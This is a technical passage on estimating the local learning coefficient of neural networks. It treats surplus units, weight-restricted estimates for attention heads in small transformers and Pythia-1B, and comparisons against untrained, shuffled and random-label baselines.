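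Under these conditions, λ is at most (M + N)H*/2 plus a term for the surplus units. Kurumadani describes this term as a shopping problem, in which the term is half the number of items one can buy, starting with the cheapest and allowing fractions of an item.

- The budget is N·S, the number of surplus incoming weights.
- The demand is M·S, the number of surplus outgoing weights, and one buys no more than this.
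- The prices are the orders of the activation's nonzero derivatives at zero, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on for tanh.
- The stock at price m is M times the number of different products of m inputs, with repeats allowed.

With one input and one output, a single surplus tanh unit adds ½ to the bound on λ. For more units, the bound is a sum of terms that require 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on units, and each term adds ½. Ten surplus units cover the first three terms and one seventh of the fourth, so they add 11/7, or about 1.57. Their 20 weights add 10 to d/2, so the gap between d/2 and λ grows by more than 8 although the function has not changed. For one input, the bound matches the values of λ found in earlier work.

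A smooth version of the four-unit network would have N = 2, M = 1 and four tanh units, two of them live. Each live unit adds 3/2 to λ, because tanh has no rescaling symmetry. The two surplus units have a budget of 4 and a demand of 2, and two items are available at price 1, so these units add at most 1 and λ is at most 3 + 1 = 4. An estimate clearly above 4 would be wrong, and deleting the surplus units should lower λ by no more than 1.

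The bound also depends on the form of the redundancy. With one input and one output, a surplus tanh unit adds at most ¼ to λ if it duplicates a live unit and at most ½ if its weights are zero. With more inputs the bound can be loose. For a linear network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs that computes the zero function, the bound is 8 but the true λ is 6.

### Noise or part of what was learned

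These methods can find idle units and directions, but the researcher still has to decide whether to exclude them when measuring λ. Bushnaq and colleagues regard a trained network as an algorithm plus noise. They point to a transformer trained on modular addition in which removing some parts lowers the loss, perhaps because training stopped before it had removed them. If two such networks behave identically once these parts are removed, Bushnaq and colleagues would treat both as implementing the same function and ignore the removed parts. On this view, λ should be measured after the removal.

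*Measuring Dead Directions* treats node-deaths as structure to keep. Symmetries are present from initialization, whereas node-deaths appeared only as the networks compressed during training, so Shirodkar classes only the symmetries as trivial. In a supporting experiment, Shirodkar trained networks with 64 hidden units to imitate a network with four. With exact targets, SGD, Adam and AdamW all drove spare units to zero. With noise added to the targets, SGD still did and Adam mostly did, but under AdamW the spare units stayed alive and fitted the noise. Dead units here distinguish networks that found the small solution from networks that overfitted, and deleting them before measuring λ would discard part of that difference.

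In the same experiments, the number of dead units depended heavily on the optimizer, so it may be weak evidence about the task. Low-rank activations are equally ambiguous. Bushnaq and colleagues regard a layer with fewer independent activations as using fewer variables, but either training or the input data can reduce the number of independent activations.

When comparing networks, it is safest to apply the same deletion rule to all of them and report the number of units removed and λ before and after deletion. For the four-unit network, λ would be 2.5 before and 2 after, with two units removed, one of which accounts for the whole change.

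## Restricting the estimate to one component

A single λ for a whole network does not show which parts account for it. Deleting a unit and re-estimating λ gives some indication, but only if the network can do without that unit. For a working component, such as an attention head, researchers instead let its weights vary while holding all other weights at their trained values. The results are most useful for comparing components of the same size and type, because these have the same internal symmetries.

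### Definition and sampler

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, split a network's weights into the weights v of one component and all the others, u. With u fixed at its trained value u*, the loss depends only on v, and the weight-restricted LLC is the λ of this loss at v*. They call it the weight-refined LLC and write it as

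λ = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0

where vol(t) is the volume of settings of v near v* whose loss is within t of the loss at v*. They also define a data-refined LLC, which uses the loss on a chosen data distribution, such as computer code, instead of the training distribution. One can combine the two.

To estimate the weight-restricted LLC, we apply the usual SGLD update to v alone:

Δv = (η/2) · [−nβ · ∇ᵥL_B(u*, v) + γ(v* − v)] + √η · ξ

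The program computes an update for all the weights and multiplies it by a mask that is 1 on the component and 0 elsewhere. The mask must apply to the noise ξ as well as the gradient, or the weights outside the component will drift. Each step still runs the whole network, so restricting the estimate saves little compute. Hitchcock and Hoogland needed about 15 minutes on a TPU v4, one of Google's AI chips, to follow one head of a small transformer through training at one step size.

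A data-refined estimate uses the new distribution for both the minibatches and the baseline loss. This can bias the estimate, because weights that minimise the loss on general text need not minimise it on code. If some change within the component lowers the loss on code, the sampler drifts towards weights with lower loss and the estimate is too low, as happens at a checkpoint where training is unfinished. A behavioural loss avoids this problem because it is zero at w* on any inputs. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary next-token loss for their estimates on code.

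### Symmetries that remain

A symmetry remains under the restriction only if every weight it changes belongs to the component. Rotating a transformer's residual stream changes the weights of every block, so this symmetry is lost when only one head's weights can vary. The changes of basis between query and key matrices, and between value and output matrices, affect only weights within a head, so they remain.

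For a full-rank head of width k without rotary encoding, the remaining symmetries have 2k² dimensions. In a model of width 256 with heads of width 32, they account for 2,048 of a head's 32,768 weights and lower the ceiling on its λ from 16,384 to 15,360. Every full-rank head in the model has the same ceiling, so these symmetries can't explain a difference in λ between two such heads. They can still affect the estimates of λ, unless one converts both heads to the balanced form before sampling.

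The restriction can also remove learned degeneracy. In Bushnaq and colleagues' example, two heads with the same attention pattern can exchange parts of their value vectors along many free directions. Moving along any of these directions changes both heads, so none of them counts towards either head's restricted LLC. A restricted LLC therefore excludes some, but not all, of both the trivial and the learned degeneracy.

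### Why the values need not add up

The table gives restricted values for the four-unit network, split first by unit and then by layer. The last column is the expected estimate under the quadratic approximation, with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100.

| Weights that vary | Number | λ | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Unit 3 (dead) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 (disconnected) | 3 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
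| *Sum over units* | 12 | 5/2 | 2.38 |
| All incoming weights | 8 | 2 | 1.75 |
| All outgoing weights | 4 | 3/2 | 1.32 |
| *Sum over layers* | 12 | 7/2 | 3.07 |
| Whole network | 12 | 5/2 | 2.01 |

The per-unit values add up to the λ of the whole network. Each live unit can still be rescaled, because its incoming and outgoing weights vary together, and the five remaining effects on the output are linearly independent.

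The values by layer add up to 1 more than λ. Rescaling a unit requires changes in both layers, so it isn't possible when either layer is fixed. Each of the two live units therefore loses a flat direction, and each loss adds ½ to the sum. The same happens in an attention head if we treat its query and key matrices as separate components. With width 256 and heads of width 32, each full-rank matrix has λ = 4,096 when the other is fixed, but the two together have λ = 7,680. These values assume, as Varadarajan and colleagues do, that every small change in the query-key product alters the predictions to first order.

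Estimates for individual units may not sum to the estimate for the whole network, even when the true values do. Here the unit estimates sum to 2.38, but the whole-network estimate is 2.01. The difference comes mostly from unit 4. With the live units fixed, the loss has curvature 1.25 in the direction of unit 4's outgoing weight, far above the sampler's threshold of 0.01. When the live units can vary too, they cancel most of the effect of changing that weight, leaving a direction with curvature 0.0029, below the threshold. Restricting the estimate to unit 4 therefore measures its contribution of ½ much more accurately than comparing whole-network estimates with and without it.

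*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun, proves a general version of this result. For a quadratic loss, the estimate for several components together is at most the sum of their separate estimates at the same settings, with equality only when the components' effects on the loss are uncoupled. Their simplest example is the loss (u + v)², where λ is ½ whether u varies alone, v varies alone, or both vary. Similarly, when unit 4 duplicates unit 1 in the four-unit network, each copy has a restricted value of 1, so the per-unit values sum to 3, while the whole network has λ = 7/3.

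When the loss is not quadratic, the sum can instead be too small. Consider a network whose output is a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. Changing either weight alone does not change the output, so both restricted values are zero. If u and v are the changes to the two weights, the output changes by −uv, the squared error is u²v², and the joint λ is ½. Ji and colleagues use this example to show how two components can back each other up, so that each appears to have no effect when measured separately.

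Fixing the other weights can create a degeneracy that the full model lacks. For the loss (y + x²)², the joint λ is ½, the same as for one ordinary quadratic direction. With y fixed at zero, the loss becomes x⁴ and the restricted λ is ¼. Restricted values are therefore not shares of a network's λ, and an unusually low one may be due to the fixed weights rather than the component.

### Changing the data

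Suppose the inputs to the four-unit network come only from the part of the unit square where x₁ > 2x₂. Unit 2 never fires there, so the data don't constrain its weights, and its restricted value falls from 1 to 0. The λ of the whole network falls from 5/2 to 1. Unit 2 retains what it learned and still computes half of the function on the full square.

With a behavioural loss, restricting the data to a subset of the training distribution can lower λ but never raise it. Suppose a fraction p of the training data is code. The loss is never negative, so the loss on all the data is at least p times the loss on code. Any weights whose loss on all the data is below ε therefore have a loss below ε/p on code. This means the low-loss region for code is at least as large when the tolerance is scaled by 1/p. Scaling the tolerance by a constant doesn't change λ, so λ for code is no higher.

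The estimate can still rise. On the narrower inputs, unit 1 always fires and its restricted λ is still 1, but its larger curvature increases from 0.75 to 1.63. With nβ = γ = 100, the expected estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Ji and colleagues state more generally that two distributions have the same λ if the ratio of their densities stays between two positive constants, although their estimates at finite settings may differ. How often a pattern occurs in the data can therefore change the estimate without changing λ.

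### Sixteen attention heads

Wang and colleagues applied both refinements to a transformer with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no feedforward layers. They trained it for about 50,000 steps on a filtered part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They classified the heads independently of the LLC, partly from attention patterns and partly by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the data. For each head, they collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most under ablation and checked which kind of pattern each token completed.

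Two heads in the first layer mainly attended to the previous token and one to the current token. Two in the second layer were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The other eleven were multigram heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens, including matching brackets, where there may be gaps between the tokens.

Wang and colleagues estimated each head's restricted LLC on the Pile and on code throughout training, then used four algorithms to cluster the heads by both curves together. In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With more clusters, the two heads that specialise in brackets and similar paired constructions also split off.

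The clusters matched the head types less closely in the first layer. With two clusters, one multigram head was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads, and with three, the result depended on the clustering algorithm. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, because standard measures of cluster quality worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. The curves clearly contain information about head type, but the close match between types and clusters depends partly on the number of clusters chosen.

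In the second layer, heads with higher restricted LLCs at the end of training tended to have memorized more multigrams. The induction heads and the bracket-matching head, which follow simple rules, had lower values. This is consistent with interpreting λ as the amount of information needed to specify a head's weights. However, the correlation covers only a handful of heads, and the multigram counts may miss much of what each head has memorized because they come from the 1,000 tokens most affected by ablating it.

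#### The two induction heads on code

At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost identical restricted values on the Pile. On code from GitHub, head 6 had a clearly higher value than head 7, and both had higher values than most of the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues had expected the induction heads' values to rise on code, because its repeated syntax and variable names make induction useful. They predicted from the gap between the two heads that head 6 was more specialised for patterns common in code.

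They tested this by ablating each head and looking at which tokens the model then predicted much worse. For head 6, these more often involved punctuation, special characters and other syntax. The two heads also developed at different times. Head 6's value on code peaked several thousand steps after head 7's, and ablations gave independent evidence of the same order.

These tests support a real difference between the heads, but do not show that the difference is in λ. If code were part of the training data and the loss were behavioural, an induction head's true λ could not be higher on code than on all the text. That bound does not strictly apply here, because Wang and colleagues used a separate code dataset and the ordinary loss. Even so, the higher estimates could come from steeper curvature on data where induction matters more often.

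#### A circuit found from the estimates

Wang and colleagues also used restricted estimates to form a new hypothesis about the network. They replaced the usual targets with the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simpler multigrams. Later in training, the first-layer multigram heads' restricted values with these targets fell relative to their values on the Pile. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that those heads were losing simple multigrams and supporting the second layer instead.

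To check this prediction from the learning coefficients, they ablated the first-layer multigram heads and passed the effect only to the second-layer head that matches brackets. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested brackets. The heads' weights also indicated stronger connections between the two layers from about the predicted time.

#### Ablation and the Hessian

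Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling (replacing a head's output with its output on a different input) also separated several types of head. Early in training, one first-layer head attended mainly to spaces, and the ablation scores made this unusual behavior clearer. The restricted LLC made the current-token head and induction head 6 easier to distinguish. By the end of training, resampling ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the restricted LLC.

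The trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its curvatures, gave a similar final ranking. Its curves for individual heads partly separated the types but were noisier, and induction head 6 could be grouped with the multigram heads. On code, the traces were too noisy to draw a conclusion from. Wang and colleagues consider the agreement between the two methods meaningful because the trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the sampler uses first derivatives at many points.

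With their settings, though, the two quantities have much in common. They used γ = 200 and nβ = 30, which puts the soft threshold on curvature at about 6.7. A direction with curvature well below this threshold adds about 0.075 times its curvature to the estimate, while a much steeper one adds at most ½. The estimate therefore resembles a trace with each direction's contribution capped at ½. This may partly explain why the estimate's curves are smoother, and it means that agreement between the estimate and the trace is weak evidence that either tracks λ.

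The comparison with the Hessian's rank has little bearing on the restricted LLC, because Wang and colleagues estimated the rank only for the whole model. In theory, half the rank is a lower bound on λ, but their estimate depended strongly on how they chose the cutoff for small eigenvalues, and they call the result preliminary and inconclusive. The rank comparison therefore doesn't justify a claim as strong as their summary that the LLC "consistently outperforms these other techniques".

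#### Other seeds and the case for rankings

Wang and colleagues trained three more networks from different random seeds. Clusters fitted to the original network mostly grouped heads of the same type together, even though some of the new networks had only one induction head. But in one network a previous-token head fell into the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. The relation between head type and curve shape is therefore not specific to one training run, though all four networks had the same architecture and training data.

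Wang and colleagues expect their estimates to order attention heads correctly, so that the head with the higher estimate also has the higher λ. They don't claim that the absolute values are accurate, because nobody knows the true λ of an attention head. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark gives some support for the ordering in linear networks. For attention heads it remains an assumption, since differences in curvature or in the scale of the weights can also change the order when many directions lie below the threshold.

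The step size is another reason to avoid relying on the estimates' absolute values. By the quadratic formula, a chain with a step size of 0.001 and these values of nβ and γ is stable only where curvature is below about 127. Wang and colleagues report Hessian eigenvalues of up to about 5,000 for the whole model during training. Curvature within a single head may be much lower, but they do not report it.

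### A test in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues asked whether restricted estimates agree with causal evidence in a much larger network. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 published checkpoints and 16 layers, each of which has eight attention heads and one feedforward block, for a total of 144 components. A head has about 2.1 million weights and a feedforward block about 33.6 million.

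The task was to predict closing brackets in strings with up to four kinds of nested bracket. The known correct algorithm is to remember which brackets are open and close the most recent one first. Pythia-1B learned it only partially. At the final checkpoint, its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

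#### Evidence from interventions

Without using learning coefficients, Ji and colleagues first identified the components that do this task. They set each component's output to zero, then restored components one by one to a heavily ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for correct over incorrect closing brackets. They used further tests of attention patterns and the paths between components to assign 26 components to five stages. These stages encode the tokens, track the open brackets, retrieve the required bracket type, turn it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction.

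They then tested this account on new strings. When they removed the directions that encode open brackets from the outputs of the components that track those brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Keeping only the directions that the account identifies preserved 76% of the model's preference for correct brackets, so the circuit is incomplete. These results are still much stronger independent evidence of function than most restricted estimates have.

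#### The SGLD sweep

Ji and colleagues first ran ordinary SGLD at every checkpoint for all 144 components, the 16 whole layers and the full model, on two versions of the task, producing 49,588 estimates. As described above in the account of symmetries, chains with these settings moved a distance several times the typical size of a weight and destroyed the model's predictions.

For the full model, the estimate was close to a restatement of the training loss. Across checkpoints, it correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the model's loss on closing brackets. The perturbed models were all about equally bad, so most of the variation came from the baseline that the estimator subtracts. The estimates for individual components did not follow the loss in this way, but in 90% of the component traces that Ji and colleagues examined, the loss was still rising when the chain ended, so these are not estimates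 of λ either.

More conventional settings didn't solve the problem. With γ = 100 and nβ = 636, none of the 48 test chains ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions. At the smaller step size, the chains also fitted their batch of data, which pushed the loss below its starting value and made the estimates negative in at least 21 of 24 cases. Holding a chain near the trained weights took a γ of about 700,000, which pulled so strongly that the loss had almost no influence on where the chain went.

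#### Estimates near the trained weights

For the main comparison, Ji and colleagues therefore replaced the task loss with a behavioural loss, the average divergence between the original model's predictions and the perturbed model's. They also measured each weight in units of the typical weight in its matrix and restricted perturbations to a region where predictions hardly changed. For the final checkpoint, they replaced SGLD with a Metropolis sampler, which rejects some proposed moves.

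The resulting estimates ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as zero ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.51 among the attention heads and 0.80 among the 16 feedforward blocks. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the overall correlation fell to 0.16, and the correlation among the heads was slightly negative. Only 177 closing brackets were available for that test, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings.

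Even the result on synthetic strings depends on how one measures the size of a weight change. When Ji and colleagues applied perturbations of equal absolute size to every weight, the correlation with ablation rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on synthetic strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. They also changed the overall scale of the perturbations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how size is measured, but it does show that the correlations are not fixed properties of the network.

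The eight heads in the first layer show the effect of redundancy. Their joint estimate was 3.90, 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates (4.14), as expected for coupled components. By contrast, ablating all eight heads together did far more damage than the sum of their individual effects. Removing one head does little damage while the others remain, so neither set of individual measurements captures how much the model depends on the group.

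#### Did the estimates add to Fisher information?

For the behavioural loss used here, the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian at the trained weights. Computing its trace requires no chain of samples, so a learning-coefficient estimate should provide information that the trace does not to justify the extra work.

At the final checkpoint, the sampled estimates added almost nothing to the Fisher traces. The two ranked the components almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.997 on synthetic strings and 0.999 on natural text. Ji and colleagues had used settings equivalent to nβ/γ = 10, where most curvatures lie below the sampler's threshold, so the estimate is close to ½ · (nβ/γ) times the trace. The high correlations also show that the sampler worked as intended.

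A larger nβ/γ brings the estimate closer to a count of constrained directions, which differs from the trace. Ji and colleagues calculated this count from the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, without sampling. It never levelled off as they raised the ratio, and near the upper end of their main range it grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase. Based on their median figures, a typical head's estimate would rise from about 0.5 at a ratio of 10 to about 2,000 at a ratio of a million. Without a plateau, neither number can serve as the head's λ.

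They also looked for effects beyond the Fisher matrix by comparing the true loss with its quadratic approximation at the same sampled weights. Where predictions stayed intact, the first correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate at a ratio of 10,000. Singular learning theory's claimed advantage over curvature lies in such higher-order terms. These terms were negligible at the scales measured, but they could still matter at the much smaller tolerances in the definition of λ.

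Estimates from the original SGLD sweep tended to rise over training along with the accuracy of a linear probe for how far back the last unmatched bracket was. The correlation was 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight scale and training step, and no measurement near the trained weights correlated as strongly with probe accuracy. But changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next were almost uncorrelated (0.02), so the association could reflect a slow trend common to both. It also comes from chains that had left the neighbourhood the LLC is meant to describe.

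#### Changes over training

Ji and colleagues used six of the 154 checkpoints to choose their settings. Across the other 148, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. Most of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared, since pairing each component's trace with the median ablation effect of all components gave 0.50. The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component. It correlated at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the median. Within the 26 circuit components, however, the count's correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which increases the trace but not the count.

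Ji and colleagues got much better results with a more direct measurement, which was how quickly the predictions change when one scales a component's whole output up or down. Changes in this quantity correlated at 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect, and once they took it into account, the Fisher trace added almost nothing. The close agreement is not surprising, since zero ablation is the extreme case of scaling the output down, but it does suggest that anyone who wants to know how much a component matters should scale its output, not perturb its weights.

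A component's restricted value can also change because other parts of the model change during training. To measure this, Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints, taking the component, the layers before it and the rest of the model from different checkpoints. For the 33 components they tested, a component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in its Fisher trace, earlier layers for 35% and the rest of the model for 44%. A rise in a head's restricted value is therefore not good evidence that the head itself has just learned something.

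The units used to measure weight changes can even determine whether a head's trace rises or falls during training. When Ji and colleagues measured weight changes relative to the final weights at every checkpoint, the trace of the first head in the first layer fell from 0.167 at initialization to 0.054 at the final checkpoint. When they used the weights at each checkpoint instead, the trace rose from 0.010 to 0.054, because the weights had grown during training. If nβ/γ is small enough that the estimate follows the trace, the same choice would determine whether that head's estimated LLC rose or fell.

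They also tested pairs of components, measuring how changing one alters the response to the other. This measure correlated weakly (about 0.15) with the part of a joint ablation's effect that the two separate ablations did not explain. For control pairs, the correlation was 0.05. The difference appeared on three independent batches of strings, so it is probably real, but it is too small to identify interacting components on its own. All of these results come from one model and one synthetic task.

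### Reading a value without evidence of function

A nonzero restricted λ means that changing the component's weights can change the loss, but the network may not be using the component. Unit 4, for example, contributes nothing to the output, yet its restricted λ is ½, half that of a live unit.

A larger value also does not mean a larger effect. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model outputs sθ plus random noise. Its λ is ½ for any positive s, but the effect of setting θ to zero grows with s². Measuring the size of an effect requires an ablation or another intervention.

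Low restricted values are harder to interpret because they have several possible causes. The head may follow a simple rule, as Wang and colleagues' induction heads do, or it may be idle, have a backup elsewhere, or lie mostly below the sampler's threshold. Ablating the head can distinguish a simple rule from idleness, but if a backup hides the effect, one has to ablate both together.

Without such tests, a restricted estimate can still support narrower claims. If two heads have the same size, full rank and balanced weights, and their estimates differ by much more than the sampling error at several values of nβ/γ, the data constrain their weights differently. If a head's estimate differs between general text and code, its weights affect predictions on the two differently. Neither result shows what a head computes or that training produced that computation, since changing an untrained head's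 weights also changes a network's predictions.

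## Comparing with untrained and randomized networks

A trained network's λ is evidence about learning only if it differs from the λ of a comparable network that did not learn the same thing. For the four-unit network, two reasonable choices of comparison lead to opposite conclusions.

### What the two networks should share

The baseline network needs the same architecture as the trained one, because λ depends on which other functions small weight changes can reach. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) compared a wide ReLU network meant to memorise the data with a linear model on Fourier features meant to generalise, using a sinusoidal regression task. The network meant to memorise had the lower estimate. This result is weak evidence about memorisation, because a linear model with independent features has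 λ equal to half its number of coefficients, however well it predicts.

Even within one architecture, the estimate can depend on the network's width. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks with squared activations to add numbers modulo a prime. The final estimate grew in proportion to the width, although networks of every width learned the task. In an experiment with autoencoders, Lakkapragada found that the estimate rose almost linearly with the rank of the input data (R² = 0.998). But the autoencoder's narrowest layer had as many units as the rank of the data, so each increase of one in rank also added more than 256 parameters, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of parameter count.

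Weight norms affect the estimate, though they don't affect λ in any simple way. If all three weights of unit 1 in the four-unit network shrink tenfold, its λ as a separate component is still 1. But with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100, its expected estimate falls from 0.94 to 0.25, because its curvatures fall a hundredfold. A freshly initialized network can therefore look more degenerate than a trained one just because its weights are small. The networks being compared also need the same data, loss, nβ and γ, since changing any one of these can shift an estimate.

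Four baselines are worth considering.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | architecture, data | everything training did, including weight growth and unit death |
| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | the weight values and norm of each layer | the arrangement of the weights |
| Training on random labels | architecture, inputs, optimizer | any rule linking inputs to labels |
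| Training on a task of known structure | architecture, optimizer | doubt about what there was to learn |

Researchers have estimated LLCs for networks trained on random labels and on tasks of known structure. No published work appears to report an LLC or a local volume for shuffled weights, or to sample a behavioural-loss LLC at fresh initialization and compare it with the trained value. The closest results for untrained networks concern the rank or trace of a curvature matrix.

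### Behavioural loss

The main obstacle to using an untrained network is that it does not sit at a minimum of the training loss, so its LLC for that loss is undefined. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this with the behavioural loss,

L_B(w) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f(x; w) − f(x; w*)‖²

where f(x; w) is the output of the network with weights w on input x, and the sum runs over the n data points. It is zero at w* and never negative, so every network is at a minimum of its own behavioural loss. For language models they suggest replacing the squared distance with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

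They also drop the limit in the definition of λ. With V(ε) the volume of nearby weights whose behavioural loss is below ε, the learning coefficient at that tolerance is

λ_B(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

and the effective parameter count is N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε). If V(ε) is exactly cε^λ, this gives λ at every tolerance. Otherwise it gives the local slope of log V against log ε. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network free of redundant parameters would need N_eff(ε) parameters to capture its behaviour up to noise of size ε.

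An absolute tolerance ε allows larger percentage changes in output when a network's outputs are small. If one network's outputs are a tenth the size of another's, the same percentage change produces a hundredth of the squared error. Setting ε to a fixed fraction of each network's mean squared output avoids this mismatch when comparing a trained network with an untrained one.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that, at a minimum of the training loss, the behavioural LLC (λ_B) is at least as high as the training-loss LLC (λ), because zero behavioural loss requires identical outputs on every data point, whereas equal training loss requires only equal average performance. For example, a model with one parameter θ, outputs (cos θ, sin θ) and target (0, 0) has a training loss of 1 for every θ, so λ = 0. Its behavioural loss rises as θ², so λ_B = ½.

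The argument can fail because it compares only the sets of exact minima, not how fast each loss rises away from them. Suppose a model with one weight w outputs w² and the target is −1. At the best weight, w = 0, the excess training loss is 2w² + w⁴, which gives λ = ½, while the behavioural loss is w⁴, which gives λ_B = ¼. The inequality holds when both losses rise quadratically away from their minima. With squared error, the excess training loss equals the behavioural loss whenever the network already makes the best possible prediction on every input.

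Measuring a trained network with its training loss and an untrained one with a behavioural loss would therefore usually make the trained network look more degenerate, relative to the untrained one, than it is. Using the behavioural loss for both removes this bias. In the four-unit network the two losses coincide, so the choice makes no difference.

### The four-unit network with random weights

Suppose we draw all 12 weights of the four-unit network from a Gaussian with mean zero. The signs of a unit's two incoming weights then determine what that unit does on the unit square.

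- With probability ¼ both are negative and the unit is dead.
- With probability ¼ both are positive and the unit is active on the whole square.
- With probability ½ the signs differ and the unit's kink, the line where it switches on, crosses the square.

Each unit whose kink crosses the square can change the output by two functions, x₁ and x₂ restricted to the side where it fires. No combination of the other units can reproduce these, because each kink lies on a different line, so each such unit adds 1 to λ. Units that are active everywhere all act through the same two functions, x₁ and x₂ on the whole square. However many of them there are, only the sum of their vectors a·w matters, so together they add 1. Dead units add nothing. Therefore

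λ = (number of units whose kink crosses the square) + (1 if any unit is active on the whole square)

The expected number of crossing kinks is 2, and the probability that at least one unit is active everywhere is 1 − (¾)⁴ ≈ 0.68, so the mean of λ is about 2.68. The full distribution follows.

| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4% | 9.0% | 31.3% | 40.6% | 18.8% |

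The trained network has λ = 5/2, about a fifth of a standard deviation below the mean of the random networks. Of the random networks, 59% have a higher value and 41% a lower one, so the trained value is typical even though the network has learned its target exactly. Removing idle units before the comparison lowers the trained network's λ to 2 and leaves the random networks' values unchanged. The trained value is still typical, since 41% of the random networks have λ of 2 or less.

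In this network, λ depends on where each unit is active and which weights are exactly zero, but not on whether the output is right. Changing unit 2's outgoing weight from 1 to −3 ruins the fit to |x₁ − x₂| but leaves the behavioural λ at 5/2. Moving unit 4's outgoing weight slightly away from zero raises λ to 3, although the output hardly changes.

We can also compare the trained network with shuffled versions of itself, permuting the eight incoming weights at random and, separately, the four outgoing weights. Three of the incoming weights are positive and five are negative. In 3/7 of shuffles, two positive weights land on the same unit and leave two dead units, where the trained network has one. Other shuffles create duplicate units. Over all shuffles, the mean λ is 2.13, and 5/7 of them have λ below 5/2. The trained network is slightly more degenerate than Gaussian weights would suggest,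 but less degenerate than most rearrangements of its own weights.

### Ranks of larger untrained networks

For larger ReLU networks, the λ of an untrained network can be found without sampling. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, study the number of independent ways a network's function can change when its weights change. On a fixed batch of inputs, this number is the rank of the matrix of output derivatives with respect to the weights. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that, outside a negligible set of weights, this rank is locally constant and depends only on which units fire on which inputs.

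If the rank is a constant r near w*, the outputs on the batch depend on only r coordinates there, and on each of them to first order. The behavioural loss is then quadratic in those r coordinates and flat in the rest, so λ is exactly r/2. Cullen and colleagues prove the same formula for a network replaced by its linear approximation at initialization. Gaussian weights lie outside the negligible set with probability one. A trained network can lie inside it, where r/2 is only a lower bound. The four-unit network does, because one of its outgoing weights is exactly zero.

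On MNIST, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found that the rank fell during training, while the highest rank attainable on any choice of inputs stayed close to the number of parameters. The fall therefore reflects how the weights respond to these particular images, not a redundancy that holds for all inputs. This is the closest published comparison of a trained and an untrained exponent, and it suggests that training produced degeneracy. But a unit that stops firing on the data lowers the rank just as a learned simplification would, so the fall alone does not show which happened.

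They also made the data artificially more complex. The rank was higher for more complex tasks, and with corrupted or highly random inputs it could reach its maximum, the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit's rescaling lowers the maximum by one.

### Random labels

A network trained on random labels has to memorize them, because no rule links inputs to labels. Training still makes its weights grow and may leave some units dead, much as training on real labels does, so this network controls for more than a freshly initialized one.

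Researchers have made this comparison in small networks trained on arithmetic modulo p, replacing addition with a random commutative operation. For networks that learned addition, the estimated LLC was close to 8p. For networks that memorised the random operation, it grew roughly as the number of training examples, 0.8p², up to a constant offset. At p = 25, this is about 200 for addition and 500 for the random operation, so with the same architecture, a learnable rule gives a much lower estimate than memorisation. Above p = 25, however, the memorising networks no longer followed the quadratic pattern well and had trouble reaching a loss near zero, so their estimates are less reliable.

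Cullen and colleagues derive theoretical values for the same kind of comparison. They are interested in grokking, in which a network memorises its training data early and generalises only much later. For a network of width K with squared activations, their formula for a generalising solution is

λ = ½ · K(3p − 1)

and for a memorising solution λ lies between ½ · p(2p − 1) and ½ · pK. They describe grokking as a move from a higher λ to a lower one, but these formulas imply the opposite. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the values in their main experiment, the generalising solution has λ = 80,896 and the memorising one at most 27,136.

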